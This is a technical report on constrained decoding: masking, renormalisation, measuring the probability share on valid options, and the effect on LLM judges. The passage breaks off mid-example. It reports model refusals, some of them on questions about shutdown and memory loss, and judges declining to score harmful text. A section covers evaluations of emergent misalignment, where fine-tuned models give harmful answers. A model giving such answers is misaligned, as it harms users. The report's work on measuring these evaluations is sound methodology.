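# Constrained decoding when a language model would rather not give a valid answer

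## How constrained decoding works and how it can force an answer

Constrained decoding forces a large language model's output to follow a required format or come from a fixed list of options. At every step, software blocks each continuation that would break the format or leave the list. Developers use it when another program has to read the output, such as a database that accepts only certain values or a marking script that expects a letter from A to D. But the software blocks an explanation, a hedge or a refusal just as it blocks a missing bracket, so the output is always an answer, even where the model, writing freely, would almost never have given one at that point.

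### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses two vocabularies, of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole text is therefore the probability of its first token times that of its second given the first, and so on to the end.

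Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the original or adjusted probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "Once upon a time". Greedy decoding continues the story with a young girl in a small village, while freer sampling continues it with rivers that run backwards.

A model's training determines which tokens it assigns high probability. A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text, so after one product review it may well produce another. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and converse. It usually addresses the question, though often after a preamble, and it sometimes declines.

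### The mask and the rescaling

The software applies the mask after the model scores the possible next tokens and before one is chosen. It uses the text so far to work out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output, leaves their scores unchanged, and sets every other score to minus infinity. *XGrammar-2* (2026), a paper on a constrained decoding engine, describes this method. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the blocked tokens get a probability of zero. The softmax then divides by a smaller sum, which raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one. This scaling is called renormalisation.

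Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the result as a formula. If p(a) is the model's probability for token a, and α is the sum of p over all valid tokens, then after the mask

q(a) = p(a) / α for a valid token, and q(a) = 0 for any other.

They call α the feasible mass. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) writes the same sum as Z, the normaliser. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) uses "probability mass on answer choices" for the total over complete options. A plainer name for all of these is the valid share, meaning the total probability the model gives to valid options before the mask is applied. There is more than one way to compute it for options longer than one token.

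The formula divides every valid token's probability by the same number, so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same. For a single token, q is the conditional probability of that token given that the next token is valid. The formula works whether a valid token was nearly certain or extremely unlikely. As Nguyen and colleagues note, it requires only that at least one valid token have a probability above zero.

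Many programs force a choice without a mask, by reporting whichever option has the highest probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this as a common way to get a classification out of a generative model. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, and for this kind of ranking, which takes the most probable of the option tokens. Applying a mask before the greedy choice turns the first formula into the second, because the mask removes the rest of the vocabulary and dividing by α doesn't change the order of the remaining tokens. Ranking the options is therefore the same operation as masked greedy decoding when each option is one token, and a scoring script can conceal anything that a mask can.

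When options are longer, the mask has to change as the model writes. Decoders often store the options in a prefix tree, as paths branching from a shared root. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a user asks for something related to soccer shoes, and the shop's list holds only "soccer gloves", "used shirts" and "used soccer shoes". At the first position, the mask allows only "soccer" and "used". If the model writes "soccer", only "gloves" can follow, so the mask raises the probability of "gloves" from 0.1 to 1. Over several tokens, such forced steps can also distort which option the model produces, because masked generation does not in general reproduce the model's own distribution over the valid outputs, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out.

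A format such as JSON allows too many outputs to list. JSON is a notation for passing data between programs, with named fields inside braces, as in {"label": "negative"}. A JSON schema states which fields must appear and what values each may hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes one common way to turn a schema into a mask. Software first compiles the schema into a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. It then compiles the regular expression into a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them as the text arrives. The software works out in advance which tokens keep the text within the pattern from each state, so during generation it only has to look up the tokens for the current state.

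Finite-state machines cannot track brackets nested to arbitrary depth, so engines handle them with a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves, and a stack that records what is still open. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company chose a grammar for this reason, and shows how the valid tokens change as the model writes. If the schema has one numeric field named "value", an opening brace is a valid first token, but it is no longer valid after the model has written `{"val`.

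In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that training alone got its model to match complicated schemas 93 per cent of the time on the company's own benchmark, and that adding the mask raised this to 100 per cent. OpenAI warned that a model could still make mistakes inside the fields, such as a wrong step in an equation. A parser will not catch these mistakes, because the output still matches the schema.

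### Two reviews with the same label

Suppose a model must label a product review "positive" or "negative", and each label is one token. For one review, the model's next-token probabilities before masking are 0.52 for "This", 0.30 for "The", 0.13 for "I", 0.03 for "negative", 0.01 for "positive" and 0.01 for all other tokens combined. For a second review, they are 0.72 for "negative", 0.24 for "positive" and 0.04 for all other tokens combined.

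| | Case 1, before the mask | Case 1, after | Case 2, before the mask | Case 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "negative" | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| "positive" | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| every other token | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| valid share | 0.04 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |

Renormalisation multiplies the two labels' probabilities by 25 in case 1 and by about 1.04 in case 2. "Negative" ends at 0.75 in both cases because the model gave it three times the probability of "positive" in each. Greedy decoding therefore returns "negative" for both reviews, and sampling returns it three times in four. Somebody who sees only the outputs cannot tell the cases apart, and logging the masked probabilities as a measure of confidence does not help, because they are also the same. The cases differ in the valid share, which is 0.04 in case 1 and 0.96 in case 2 before masking, but always 1 afterwards. To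 recover the original share, the software must also run the softmax on the unmasked scores, which a program that needs only a label has no reason to do.

Without a mask, greedy decoding would have produced "negative" for the second review and "This" for the first. "This" might have opened "This review is negative", "This review praises the camera but complains about the battery", or "This is a question about delivery times". The mask rules out all of these at the first word. It returns the label with the highest probability given that the output must start with a label, which may or may not match what the full sentence would have said.

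In this report, a model "resists" a constraint, or "would rather not" answer within it, when most of its probability lies outside the valid set. The terms apply equally whether the model would have refused or would just have begun its reply with a line break, so they don't imply will or reluctance.

In real cases, the valid answers can have a combined probability far below 0.04. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of a hundred readers would get it right. The model was to reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On one item, which the paper prints in full, the probability of "A", an answer to the quoted question, rounded to 1.0. The first tokens of the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five trillionths. Nearly all of that was on the digit 5,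 so renormalising over those first tokens gives "50" a probability of about 98 per cent. When the model wrote freely, it answered "A" and then, on the next line, "50". The forced and free numbers agree here, but the 98 per cent score doesn't show that the model would have answered the quoted question first.

### Why the probability lies elsewhere

Often the model would have reached one of the options a few words later. Instruction-tuned models tend to write out their reasoning before giving a result, and a mask that requires the label immediately prevents this. A sample schema in OpenAI's announcement allows for reasoning by placing a field for the steps before the answer field. Conversational openings also delay the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, describe replies that start with "Sure", and Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "I believe the answer is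 A". In an illustration by Reddy and colleagues, the model is prompted for JSON, but most of the first token's probability is on the beginnings of ordinary sentences, such as "Ok".

The model may also favour a correct answer that is worded differently from the one on the list. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. If only one of them is on the list, any probability given to the other counts as invalid. Wiegreffe and colleagues use a question about what a person should use to submerge themselves in water, with "puddle" and "whirlpool bath" as the choices. "Bathtub" is a sensible answer, but any probability the model gives it lowers the valid share.

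Refusals differ because no option appears later in the sentence. Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-7b-Chat, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, refused about half of a set of public-opinion questions. It also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. A program that compares the probabilities of the answer letters still gets a letter for each refused question. Some commercial services allow refusals. OpenAI's lets a model decline an unsafe request even under a strict schema, and returns the refusal in a separate field. A model restricted to a bare list of labels can't refuse, and must choose a label even when none fits, as with a "review" that only asks when the shop opens.

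Sometimes the fault is in the prompt, which may never mention the required format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) excluded the combination of a mask and a prompt without format guidance from their experiments because it produced incoherent text. Guo and colleagues traced other failures to details that developers could easily miss. An instruction inside quoted material can lead the model to answer that material, as in the hundred readers case. With two of the models they tested, the prompt lacked a final space, so the most probable next token was usually a space or a line break rather than an answer option.

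How often current models fail to give a valid answer varies widely. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models what they would prefer on matters such as shutdown and loss of memory, using five prompt formats and no mask. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a usable answer every time, and four others did so in more than 98 per cent of calls. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers 63.3 per cent of the time, refused 18.4 per cent of the time, gave malformed replies 14.7 per cent of the time, and hedged or deflected in most of the rest. Hermes, built on Llama 3.1, gave usable answers only 37.1 per cent of the time, in part because about a third of its replies ran into the length limit. Across the models, a format that asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes drew usable answers 71.9 per cent of the time, compared with 92.3 per cent for one that graded intensity in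 words. These figures count finished replies and are not valid shares, and models are more likely to refuse questions on this subject than on most others. Still, they show that the amount a mask has to override on the same questions can range from almost nothing to a great deal, depending on the model.

### Where people meet the problem

Classification is the clearest case, whether there are two sentiment labels or nearly six million entity names, as in one task that Ye and colleagues ran. Multiple-choice tests are another, since many are scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, without using a written reply. Developers also use models to grade text, including the output of other models, and the grading software often takes the score from a fixed set of tokens. Guo and colleagues found this in 12 of the 44 annotator configurations of AlpacaEval, a tool in which one model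 judges another's answers. In a tool call, a model fills in the arguments of a function that a program then runs. OpenAI's sample function for searching a table of orders allows six comparison symbols, from "=" to "!=". If a user asks for orders with a status "similar to" cancelled, the model will still pick one of the six, and the program will run the search.

Some survey researchers, like Hung, ask a model for its own preferences. Others ask it to predict how a person with a given background would reply, where forcing a choice can work well. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a closed answer across 32 million simulated responses to political surveys in the United States and Germany. Methods that restricted the model's output to a set format matched the human respondents best overall. Masking is therefore not harmful in itself,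 even when the model was not going to open with a valid option. But the study measured replies against what people had said, so it leaves open whether a forced reply matches what the model would have said on its own account.

Researchers agree on how the mask is calculated but disagree about what goes wrong when answers get worse. Reddy and colleagues argue that the mask itself makes answers worse by forcing the model to produce text to which it assigns low probability. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the part of the prompt that asks for a format, and Nguyen and colleagues support them with experiments in which the mask does no harm once the prompts match. A third view, which draws on work by Wang and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues, is that a forced choice may not be the model's own answer, since without the mask the model might have chosen another option, declined,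 or replied to something else.

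## How to measure the share of probability on valid options

To measure the valid share, software runs the softmax on the scores from before the mask, adds up the probabilities of the valid tokens, and stores the total with the answer. Most of the work is deciding which tokens to count. The model already computes the scores, so anyone who runs a model on their own machines can get the total with little extra computation.

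### Reading the probabilities at the answer position

For a bare label, the relevant position is the first token of the reply. For JSON, the share can be measured at two positions. At the opening brace, it shows how likely the model was to start with JSON. After `{"label": "`, it shows how likely the model is to put a listed label into a field that is already open. The two shares can differ widely, since a model that was about to write "Ok" may still give nearly all its probability to the labels once the brace and field name are in place. Both are worth recording, because a developer who records only the share at the label will miss that the mask changed how the reply opened.

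If the model reasons before it answers, the share measured at the answer position depends on what that particular piece of reasoning concluded. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured a related effect in models that score text. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's scores for single texts had an average standard deviation of 0.103 when it scored immediately and 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. These figures measure the spread among valid scores, not the valid share, but in both cases a single measurement after one piece of reasoning can make the model look more decided than it would be over many attempts.

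The next step is to merge the variants of each option. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually have separate tokens for "negative", "Negative" and " negative" with a leading space. Suppose a model gives 0.05 to "negative", 0.20 to "Negative", 0.02 to "positive" and 0.63 to "Positive", and the mask allows only the lower-case forms. The valid share over the permitted tokens is 0.07, and the forced answer is "negative". After merging, "negative" has 0.25 and "positive" has 0.65, so the model was 90% likely to give a valid answer, and the more likely one was "positive".

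The strict total, which counts only the tokens the mask permits, shows how much probability the mask overrides. The merged total better indicates whether the model was about to give one of the answers. A large gap between the two usually points to a formatting fault, such as the missing final space that Guo and colleagues found. Merging fragments requires care, since a token such as "Pos" can begin "Possibly" as well as "Positive".

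Two details of the arithmetic cause errors. Software normally reports the natural logarithms of probabilities, so the program has to convert each one back before adding. The share also depends on temperature, the number by which the scores are divided before the softmax. Temperatures below 1 concentrate probability on the leading tokens. The review with a valid share of 0.04 in the earlier example would have a share of about 0.003 at a temperature of 0.5, with the same model and prompt. Comparisons are only meaningful at one fixed temperature, and 1 is the natural choice because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

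### Options longer than one token

When options are several tokens long, a reply can start with a valid token and then stop matching any valid option. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort emails into "No refund" and "Full refund", each two tokens long. At the first position, the model assigns probability 0.60 to "No", 0.10 to "Full" and 0.30 to everything else. After "No", "refund" has probability 0.05, because most replies that start with "No" would continue as something like "No order number given". After "Full", "refund" has probability 0.90.

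The first-step valid share counts the tokens that can begin an option, so it is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. The whole-option valid share counts complete options:

(0.60 × 0.05) + (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12.

Masked greedy decoding picks "No" and then has to add "refund", which gives "No refund", even though "Full refund" is three times as probable when the model scores the complete options. The 0.70 alone would give a developer little reason to worry about this.

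If no option is the beginning of another, the whole-option share cannot be larger than the first-step share, because a text cannot be more probable than its first token. The whole-option share is the better measure, but it takes more computation because the software has to run every option through the model. This is easy for five labels but impractical for millions of entity names or for a JSON schema with free fields.

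For large sets there is a way to estimate it from masked samples. At each step of a masked generation the software records the valid share at that step, and at the end it multiplies these shares together. Write q(y) for the probability that masked sampling produces the output y, P(y) for the unmasked model's probability of y, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the shares along the way. Each step's renormalisation divides by that step's share, so

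P(y) = q(y) × s₁ × s₂ × … .

Summed over all valid outputs, the left side is the whole-option valid share, and the right side is the average, over masked samples, of the product of shares. In the refund example, masked sampling produces "No refund" six times in seven, with a product of 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035, and "Full refund" one time in seven, with a product of 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. The weighted average is 0.12, as before. The estimate requires sampling at temperature 1, since greedy decoding returns the same path every time. It also requires many samples, because the rarer path here contributes three quarters of the total.

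If one option begins with another, adding their probabilities can count some texts twice, and the sum can exceed 1. For example, the probability of the string "2" includes every text that starts with that token, so it already includes "200" if that option starts with the same token. Wiegreffe and colleagues prove that the sum cannot exceed 1 when no option is a prefix of another. They found that this condition failed for at most 24 of 1,140 multiple-choice questions in their MMLU sample, 5 of 500 in CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and none of 500 in OpenbookQA (elementary science).

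Adding an end marker to every option, such as a closing quotation mark or a line break, removes the overlap. It also prevents a false positive with one-token options. "A" is a valid reply to a multiple-choice question, but it is also the first word of "A person in this situation should see a doctor". Without the end marker, the share includes the probability of that sentence.

### When the outside probability could change the choice

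Wiegreffe and colleagues define the whole-option valid share, their "probability mass on answer choices", as

PMA(L, x) = Σ P(ℓ | x), summed over every option ℓ in the list L,

where x is the prompt. They wanted it as a way to measure surface form competition, in which synonyms take probability from a listed option. Holtzman and colleagues give an example with the most populous nation in North America. With "USA" and "Canada" as the options, GPT-3 gave the correct answer a higher probability. When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gave "Canada" the higher probability. Nothing about the question had changed, but most of the probability for the right country now sat on wordings that were not on the list.

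To fix this exactly, one would add up the probability of every wording of each option and compare those totals. Wiegreffe and colleagues define the amount of competition as the difference between these totals and the probabilities of the listed wordings. Nobody can list every synonym, so nobody can compute the amount directly. But all the missing synonyms lie outside the valid set, so together they cannot hold more than 1 − PMA. It follows that synonyms cannot change which option comes first if

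1 − PMA < P(top option) − P(second option).

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would rise only to 0.45, still below 0.55. Of the two reviews in the earlier example, one meets the condition and the other doesn't.

| | Top option | Second option | Gap | Outside the options | Could synonyms change the choice? |
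|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Whirlpool bath" or "puddle" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | No |
| Review, case 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 | Yes |
| Review, case 2 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.04 | No |

Rearranged, the condition holds when the valid share is greater than 1 / (1 + d), where d is the gap between the top two options after renormalisation. In both reviews the masked probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so d is 0.5 and the share has to exceed two thirds. If they were 0.51 and 0.49, it would have to exceed 0.98. Since d cannot be greater than 1, an answer with a valid share of one half or less cannot meet the condition, whatever the masked probabilities are.

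How often real answers meet this condition depends heavily on the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested several models from the GPT-3 period on questions from MMLU. When the prompt for GPT-3 davinci, a base model, included lettered options but no worked example, 1.1 per cent of questions met the condition. With one worked example, 88.2 per cent did, and with eight, 98.4 per cent did. When the prompt left out the options, the figure stayed below 5 per cent even with eight examples.

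In the same experiments, showing the options without the question raised the valid share on MMLU from about zero to 67 per cent, averaged over the models. Adding the question raised it by only about three more percentage points. A model can therefore put most of its probability on the listed answers without having seen the question. The share mainly measures whether the model has picked up the format, and Wiegreffe and colleagues found that raising it did not always raise accuracy.

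The condition is less useful when the outside probability belongs to a refusal. It assumes the worst case, in which all the probability outside the options belongs to other wordings of the runner-up. That is a reasonable concern with "bathtub", but "I can't judge this" is not another wording of "positive" or "negative". Suppose "negative" has 0.65, "positive" has 0.05 and a refusal has the remaining 0.30. The gap is 0.60, so the condition holds and "negative" is safely ahead. But a model that samples freely would still decline three times in ten, which the condition doesn't measure. The condition can also fail when the order is safe. If a refusal has 0.90, "negative" 0.09 and "positive" 0.01, it fails even though there are no synonyms that could reverse the order.

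It therefore helps to record the most probable tokens outside the valid set along with the share. Holtzman and colleagues note that generic replies such as "I don't know" often get high probability, and a developer would want to treat these differently from a synonym or a line break. The first token is often not enough to distinguish them, since "I" can begin "I can't help with that" as easily as "I think it's positive". Ten or twenty unmasked replies to a handful of low-share items will usually show whether the model is declining to answer or wording its answer differently.

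A program can rank options by an adjusted score, but it should compute the share from the original probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues propose ranking options by how much the question raises each one's probability, measured by dividing its probability after the full prompt by its probability after a short neutral one. As Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, these ratios can exceed 1 and don't form a probability distribution, so their sum is not a valid share.

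### Interfaces that return only part of the distribution

Many interfaces return only the k most probable tokens at each position, so we can only bound the valid share. The lower bound is the total probability of the visible valid tokens, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the visible invalid tokens. For the first review with k = 4, the interface would return "This", "The", "I" and "negative". Only "negative" is valid, with probability 0.03, and the other three total 0.95, so the valid share lies between 0.03 and 0.05. The true value is 0.04.

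The upper bound can sometimes be tightened. No hidden token can be more probable than the least probable visible one, so if only two valid options are hidden and the smallest visible probability is 0.001, those two can add at most 0.002. If variants of an option have been merged, each hidden variant counts as a separate token in this calculation.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, returns the top k and the token it actually chose, even when that token is not among the top k. Its code also allows a caller to request the whole vocabulary or a specified set of token numbers, and the specified set is the more convenient for a short list of labels. An answer on the vLLM forum, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, suggests giving any token missing from the top k a very low default, such as a log-probability of −100. That is harmless as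 long as one remembers that the resulting sum is a lower bound. When most of the options are out of sight, it can be far too low.

A more serious problem is that some software reports probabilities after masking, when the valid share is always 1, which can be mistaken for a good result. In vLLM, whether the reported probabilities are masked depends on the kind of mask the caller uses. By default, the sampler, which is the part of the program that picks tokens, copies the log-probabilities before it applies a simple list of allowed tokens, so the reported numbers are unmasked when the caller uses such a list. The caller can also choose a "processed" mode, which copies them afterwards.

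vLLM handles JSON schemas and other grammars differently. According to AWS's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, a guide to running vLLM on Amazon's own chips, standard vLLM applies the grammar mask after the model returns its scores and before the sampler runs. The code quoted in *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive* follows the same order, and vLLM's *structured outputs* module sets the blocked scores to minus infinity. If the steps run in this order, the scores reach the sampler already masked, and even the log-probabilities that vLLM labels "raw" would give a valid share of 1 under a schema. This is an inference that the documentation does not state. The problem is worse on Amazon's chips, because AWS applies the mask on the chip, which then returns only the chosen tokens and no scores.

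One test call will show whether a server reports probabilities from before or after masking, even if its documentation doesn't say. The developer sends a prompt that the model would certainly answer with a sentence, such as a request for a short story, and applies a mask that permits only "yes" and "no". If the reported probabilities of those two words add up to 1, the server is reporting masked values. In that case, the developer can send each real prompt twice, once with the mask to get the answer and once without it to read the probabilities of the first token. For a later position, such as a label inside JSON, the second call has to include the text that comes before the label.

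### Estimating the share by sampling

If a service returns no probabilities, a developer can still estimate the valid share by sampling free text several times and counting the valid replies. The count should include only replies that consist of an option from the first token on. A reply such as "Sure, it's negative" contains a usable answer, but the mask would have prevented it. Such replies are worth counting separately, to distinguish delayed answers from refusals.

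Sampling has to use the model's full distribution. At a temperature of zero, all the replies will be much the same, so twenty of them provide little more information than one. Settings that cut off improbable tokens before sampling, such as top-k and top-p, can remove the valid options altogether, making the count zero whatever their original probability.

If none of 20 sampled replies is valid, this rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only valid shares above about 14 per cent. For a valid share s, the chance that all 20 replies are invalid is (1 − s)²⁰, which equals 5 per cent when s = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. A review with a true share of 4 per cent would produce no valid replies in 44 per cent of such samples. If none of 100 replies is valid, the limit falls to about 3 per cent, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 replies. Distinguishing one chance in a thousand from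 one in a trillion would take an impractical number of replies, but most decisions don't require it.

The uncertainty is wider still when the share is near the middle of the range. If 12 of 20 replies are valid, a 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. An evaluation tool documented by Drupal, the website software project, stores this interval beside every pass rate so that a rate from 12 questions looks less certain than one from 400. It would be useful to report a sampled valid share in the same way. For a large dataset, it is often more sensible to estimate the average share from a few replies to each of many items than to estimate the share precisely for every item. However, an average can hide a small group of items on which the model nearly always refuses.

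### Scores written by a model

Models that grade text, often called judges, rely heavily on next-token probabilities. A judge that must reply with a number from 1 to 10 produces many ties if the program keeps only the most probable number, so researchers often average all the numbers on the scale, weighting each by its probability. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two methods on judging tasks with known human preferences, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

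The effect of a low valid share on such a score depends on whether the formula divides by the total probability on the numbers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as the sum of each number times its next-token probability, without this division as printed. Suppose a judge on a scale of 0 to 100 puts 0.30 on "90" and 0.70 on words that open a comment or a refusal. The score is 27 without the division, which makes a reluctant judge look harsh, and 90 with it, which hides the reluctance. Neither number is a good summary of a judge that mostly would not have given a score, but storing the valid share of 0.30 with either one would show that reluctance.

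Such judges exist. Girrbach and colleagues report that Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, failed entirely under probability-weighted scoring because it did not follow prompts that asked for a bare rating. Wang, Zhang and Choi got usable results from the same model with the averaging method, including 75.2 per cent accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. The prompts differed between the studies, so the contrast doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that developers cannot treat a judge's tendency to start with a number as a fixed property of the model.

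Research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of examples gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects, uses these scores for its main figures. Betley and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2025. *Position* (2026) describes a later use, in which researchers generated 150 answers to each of eight open questions and had GPT-4o mini score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They calculated each score as an average weighted by the probabilities of the top 20 tokens. An answer counted as misaligned if its coherence was above 50 and its alignment below 30. For one model, trained on a dataset of aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88 per cent) counted as misaligned.

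The description goes from the top 20 probabilities to the average without addressing the valid share, which matters in two places. The scale has 101 possible scores and the interface shows only 20 tokens, so some of the probability on valid numbers may be hidden. The program also needs a rule for when few of the 20 tokens are numbers. In the example above, an answer that deserves a 90 for alignment drops below the cut-off of 30 if the program doesn't divide by the valid share. If the judge also puts little probability on numbers for the coherence question, the answer falls below 50 there and is excluded from the count. The direction of the error therefore depends on which question has the low valid share.

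The measurement also depends on how the tokeniser splits numbers. Qwen3-4B, the model in Guo and colleagues' example of the hundred readers, has a tokeniser that splits "50" into single digits, so the token "5" could begin "5", "50" or "57". For such a judge, the first-step share overstates how much probability lies on any one score, and a program that treats "5" as a score of five would be wrong. The whole-option share, with an end marker after each number, avoids both problems.

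The share of probability on valid options is easiest to overlook in yes-or-no judgements. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a third condition to the definition of emergent misalignment, which is that the answer must fall outside the subject of the training data. To check this, the researchers instruct a judge to reply with only 1 or 0 and compare the log-probabilities of the two digits. As with the two reviews, the label would be the same whatever the valid share, so only a separate sum of the two digits' probabilities would show that the judge would probably have written something else.

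Judges can disagree about the same answers. The post *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* compares three judges on a fixed set of 400 answers, using the same cut-offs. Of the answers each judge scored, a version of GPT-4o rated 9.85 per cent as misaligned, GPT-OSS 5.75 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 0.50 per cent. The test did not measure valid shares, so the spread may come entirely from how the judges interpreted the rubric. Recording the shares would at least help distinguish a judge that rated an answer harmless from one that was not going to score it.

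### Choosing a threshold

A threshold on the share can determine when to discard a score or send an item to a person, but no single value suits every task. If the worry is synonyms, Wiegreffe and colleagues' condition gives a cut-off for each answer, which is never lower than one half and rises towards 1 as the top two options get closer in probability. If the worry is refusals, a share of 0.80 means that the unmasked model would have left the valid set one time in five. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a forced answer could do. Mislabelling a product review does little harm, but a tool call that cancels the wrong order might do a lot.

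The most defensible way to set a threshold for the share is to test it on the task itself. A developer can collect both the masked answer and free text for a few hundred items, have a person read the free text, and look for the share below which the two start to disagree. The result will not carry over to another model or prompt. Adding a single worked example took GPT-3 davinci from almost never meeting the synonym condition to meeting it on most questions, and a change of that size would make a threshold set beforehand meaningless. Shares are also easier to read on a logarithmic scale, because the low ones can range from a few hundredths down to trillionths and an ordinary chart puts them all in its first column.

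Discarding low-share answers can itself introduce bias. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are harmful, and a judge declines to score 6 of the harmful ones and 4 of the other 90. If the program drops all ten, 4 harmful answers remain among 90, and the rate falls from 10 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Judges may well decline to score harmful text more often, so a rate should always come with the number of items left out. As a blunt safeguard, Drupal's tool fails a whole run if it could score fewer than half of the questions, whatever scores the others received.

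The final result is also worth computing at several thresholds. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* recommends plotting curves over the alignment and coherence cut-offs instead of reporting one yes-or-no rate, and the same reasoning applies to the valid share. If the misalignment rate is about the same whether the program discards scores with a share below 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If the rate doubles between two of those values, much of the finding depends on answers that the judge would mostly not have given, and somebody needs to read them.

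## The view that masking itself lowers answer quality

According to Reddy and colleagues, every step with a low valid share pushes the text further from what the model would have written. The result is often an answer that passes the format check but is incorrect.

### How far the mask moves the model

The argument starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the masked distribution q and the unmasked distribution p, it is

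D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) × log( q(a) / p(a) ), summed over the valid tokens a.

Renormalisation divides every valid token's probability by the valid share α, so the ratio q(a) / p(a) is 1/α for every token in the sum. The weights q(a) add up to one, which leaves

D(q‖p) = log(1/α).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the two product reviews in the earlier example, the share of 0.04 gives 3.2 nats and the share of 0.96 gives 0.04 nats. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) contains the same derivation. Both papers also show that no other distribution over the valid tokens is closer to p, so at any single step the mask makes the smallest change that guarantees a valid token.

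The divergence between masked and unmasked texts is the sum of log(1/share) over all the steps, averaged over masked outputs. Reddy and colleagues call this sum the "projection tax". Ten steps with a share of 0.9 add about 1.05 nats, about as much as one step with a share of 0.35, so masking can shift the model's distribution considerably over a long JSON object even when no single step has a low share.

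The same shares determine which valid outputs gain most. Rearranged, the formula behind the sampling estimate of the whole-option share gives an output's masked probability as its unmasked probability divided by the shares along its path:

q(y) = P(y) / (s₁ × s₂ × …).

Reddy and colleagues describe the effect as a pull towards text that is easy to keep valid. But the formula implies the opposite, because it gives the largest boost to outputs whose path contained the lowest shares, and those are the outputs the model was least inclined to finish validly.

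A large divergence doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. In Guo and colleagues' example of the hundred readers, a share of about five trillionths gives a divergence of 26 nats, yet the forced and free numbers agreed. Reddy and colleagues connect divergence to quality through a known inequality. If quality is a score from 0 to 1, the average scores of two distributions can differ by at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence. For a share of 0.96 the limit is 0.14, so the mask can do little damage. For a share of 0.04 the limit is 1.27, which is uninformative because two such scores can never differ by more than 1.

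In the formula for q(y), no share is larger than 1, so dividing by the shares never lowers the probability of a valid output. If a scoring program accepts only valid outputs, and the mask permits everything the program accepts, sampling with the mask returns a correct answer at least as often as sampling without it from the same prompt. Any case against masking therefore has to compare it with something else, such as a better way of producing valid text, or free text in which a correct answer counts however the model phrases it.

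### Valid beginnings with improbable endings

Suppose the only valid strings are AX and BY. The model starts with A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. After A, the probability of X is 0.1, because the model would usually continue with something invalid. After B, the probability of Y is 0.9.

| | Probability without a mask | Shares along the path | Masked step by step | Conditioned on being valid |
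|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 1, then 0.1 | 60% | 14% |
| BY | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1, then 0.9 | 40% | 86% |

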